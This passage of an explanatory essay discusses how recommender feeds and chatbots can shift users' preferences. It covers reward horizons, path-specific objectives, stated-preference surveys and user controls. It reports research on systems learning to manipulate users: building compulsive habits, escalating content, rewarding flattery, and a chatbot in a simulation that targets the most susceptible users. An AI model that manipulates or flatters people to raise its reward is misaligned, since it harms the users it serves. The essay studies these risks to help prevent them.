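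But a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence, such as the loss of engagement from clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. With a longer horizon, though, the system might learn to build compulsive habits because doing so increases its reward. Developers therefore can't choose a horizon that is safe for every kind of influence. A short horizon also wouldn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, since the next conspiracy theory gives a reward of 100 immediately.

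A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than it appears to. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts how long a session will last after each possible video and picks the video with the longest prediction. It chooses one video at a time, but its developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces. Those sessions include the results of its later choices, so each round slightly improves the whole sequence of choices. In theory, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session. This requires accurate predictions and users who otherwise stay the same, so real systems may fall well short of that policy.

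Finally, shorter horizons can't prevent the escalation in the earlier toy model, because that feed already looked only one step ahead.

### Ignoring gains from changing the user

Developers could instead keep a long horizon but give the system no credit for changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a robot fetching ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the robot does. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long route.

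For a feed, the user's preferences take the place of the person on the path. The system estimates how those preferences would have developed under some default, such as random recommendations, and scores its plans as if they had developed that way. It can still plan for other effects, such as loyalty earned by good service. A company couldn't measure these scores directly beyond a single step, because no experiment can expose a user to one feed while giving them the preferences another would have produced. The company would need a simulation or further assumptions.

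Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, where seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

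The method therefore makes a system safe only if the user's preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. Habituation is a harder case, because exposure can dull a response even if no one benefits. In the toy model of escalation, a system that took the user's current adaptation level as given at each step would escalate exactly as before. Holding the level at its starting value would stop the escalation, but this is the same as using initial reward, which risks locking in a poor start. The penalty on estimated preference shifts is more useful here because it also counts side effects, but it depends on estimates that can be badly wrong.

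### Asking people what they want

Companies can also rank content by stated preference, meaning what people say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten posts from each of two Twitter feeds, one ranked by engagement and one chronological, for 806 users, and asked them whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. On average, people rated the posts chosen by engagement slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts chosen by engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological feed.

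The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer posts by the other political side. Attacks on people's own side fell, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favor of less hostile ones, the feed was much less hostile and had no extra tilt toward people's own side.

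The study reranked only about twenty posts per person, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better. But most people never fill in a survey about their feed, so platforms rarely have these answers.

Stated preferences help when habits or impulses distort choices. If Gita says she wants fewer violent clips but keeps tapping them, asking her gives the system information that her clicks don't. But if six months on the feed have changed her considered preferences, she will ask for violent clips as well as choose them. Milli and colleagues surveyed people at one point in time, so they couldn't test whether answers change in this way.

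A company could also wait before asking users for feedback. People may see through clickbait by the next day, and someone who has taken a week off will have recovered from some of the habituation. Delayed feedback is therefore better than a click at distinguishing a passing state from a taste. But like final reward, it may come from someone the feed has already changed. Comparing the answers with ones the person gave before joining would help, if the company has them.

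### Controls that people set themselves

Platforms have recently made it easier for people to say what they want. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes controls that Meta announced for Facebook in October 2026. People can state their interests in their own words, and the recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram and TikTok offer topic controls, and Threads lets people address its algorithm in a public post.

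The difficulty comes when later behavior conflicts with a request. Meta combines what people write with its existing signals, and TikTok's topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Suppose a system lets a request for fewer disaster videos offset 50 views of them, and the person still watches ten a day. After five days, the views have canceled the request. But someone who asks for help with a habit will probably continue it for a while.

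Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the person deliberately changes it. The response to a softer "show less" request could still adapt to behavior. He would also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and have platforms explain what will replace it. A full reset is less precise, and Instagram's version starts learning from behavior again immediately.

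European law covers only part of this. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters and the ways people can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

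Lasting controls make sense if habits and cravings change more than tastes, because they let a person's considered choice outweigh hundreds of impulsive ones. They work less well when the earlier and later choices are both deliberate. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Letting her lift the ban starting the next day would be a reasonable compromise, since a passing craving would fade by then but a real change of mind would last. But controls can't protect people who never open the settings, or who no longer want protection because their preferences have already changed.

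### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take these difficulties as a sign that AI systems shouldn't aim at people's preferences at all. They argue that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons. When someone learns something new, the system can serve the better-informed preference. But when preferences drift, or adapt to an addictive environment, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason to serve either.

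Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have a general-purpose assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should help set. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It gives more weight to the person's values than to a passing request, and it lets those values grow without manipulating them. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the decision to the person. They still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can readily trade quality against cost.

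They also point out that much chatbot training already works this way. Developers ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful, so raters judge it against a standard rather than report what they want. A user's growing taste for flattery need not affect those judgments, but it can affect thumbs-up ratings and return visits, which come from the users themselves.

One objection is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. If Gita, an adult, picks violent clips every evening, a company has little standing to decide that comedies better fit her real values. Diana may have good reasons to stay on the couch. A company might also describe whatever suits its business as its users' deeper values.

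This objection is strong when a company secretly replaces a person's choice with its own judgment, but much weaker when the system enforces a limit the person asked for, as participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did. Following every click isn't neutral either, because whatever a feed shows may influence people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that public health campaigns already treat preferences formed by addiction or misinformation as fair targets for change. They want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, with bounds against manipulation. But to enforce such bounds, regulators or companies would need to measure preference shifts far better than anyone has so far.

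### If people's preferences change only a little

Better questions and lasting controls would be worth having even if feeds and chatbots turned out to change people very little, because satiation, habit and clickbait distort the evidence from choices even if tastes never change. Milli and colleagues found a gap between engagement and stated preference in a study that didn't follow people over time.

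If Bob's preferences hardly changed, the choice between the eight objectives would matter less. Scoring by his earlier or later preferences would give nearly the same result, and locking in the earlier ones would do him little harm.

A small shift would also weaken the incentive to influence, though it might not remove it. In the first step, influence earns Bob's system 110 less reward than inaction, and in each later step it earns 90 more. If each later step earned only 1 more, influence would overtake inaction in total reward at step 112 instead of step 3. A training run or a three-month company test could easily miss such a small, delayed gain. If the initial loss shrank in proportion, influence would overtake inaction as early as before, but the gain would be small.

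A small average change can also hide large changes in a few people. A system may learn to single out the most susceptible users, as the chatbot did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.
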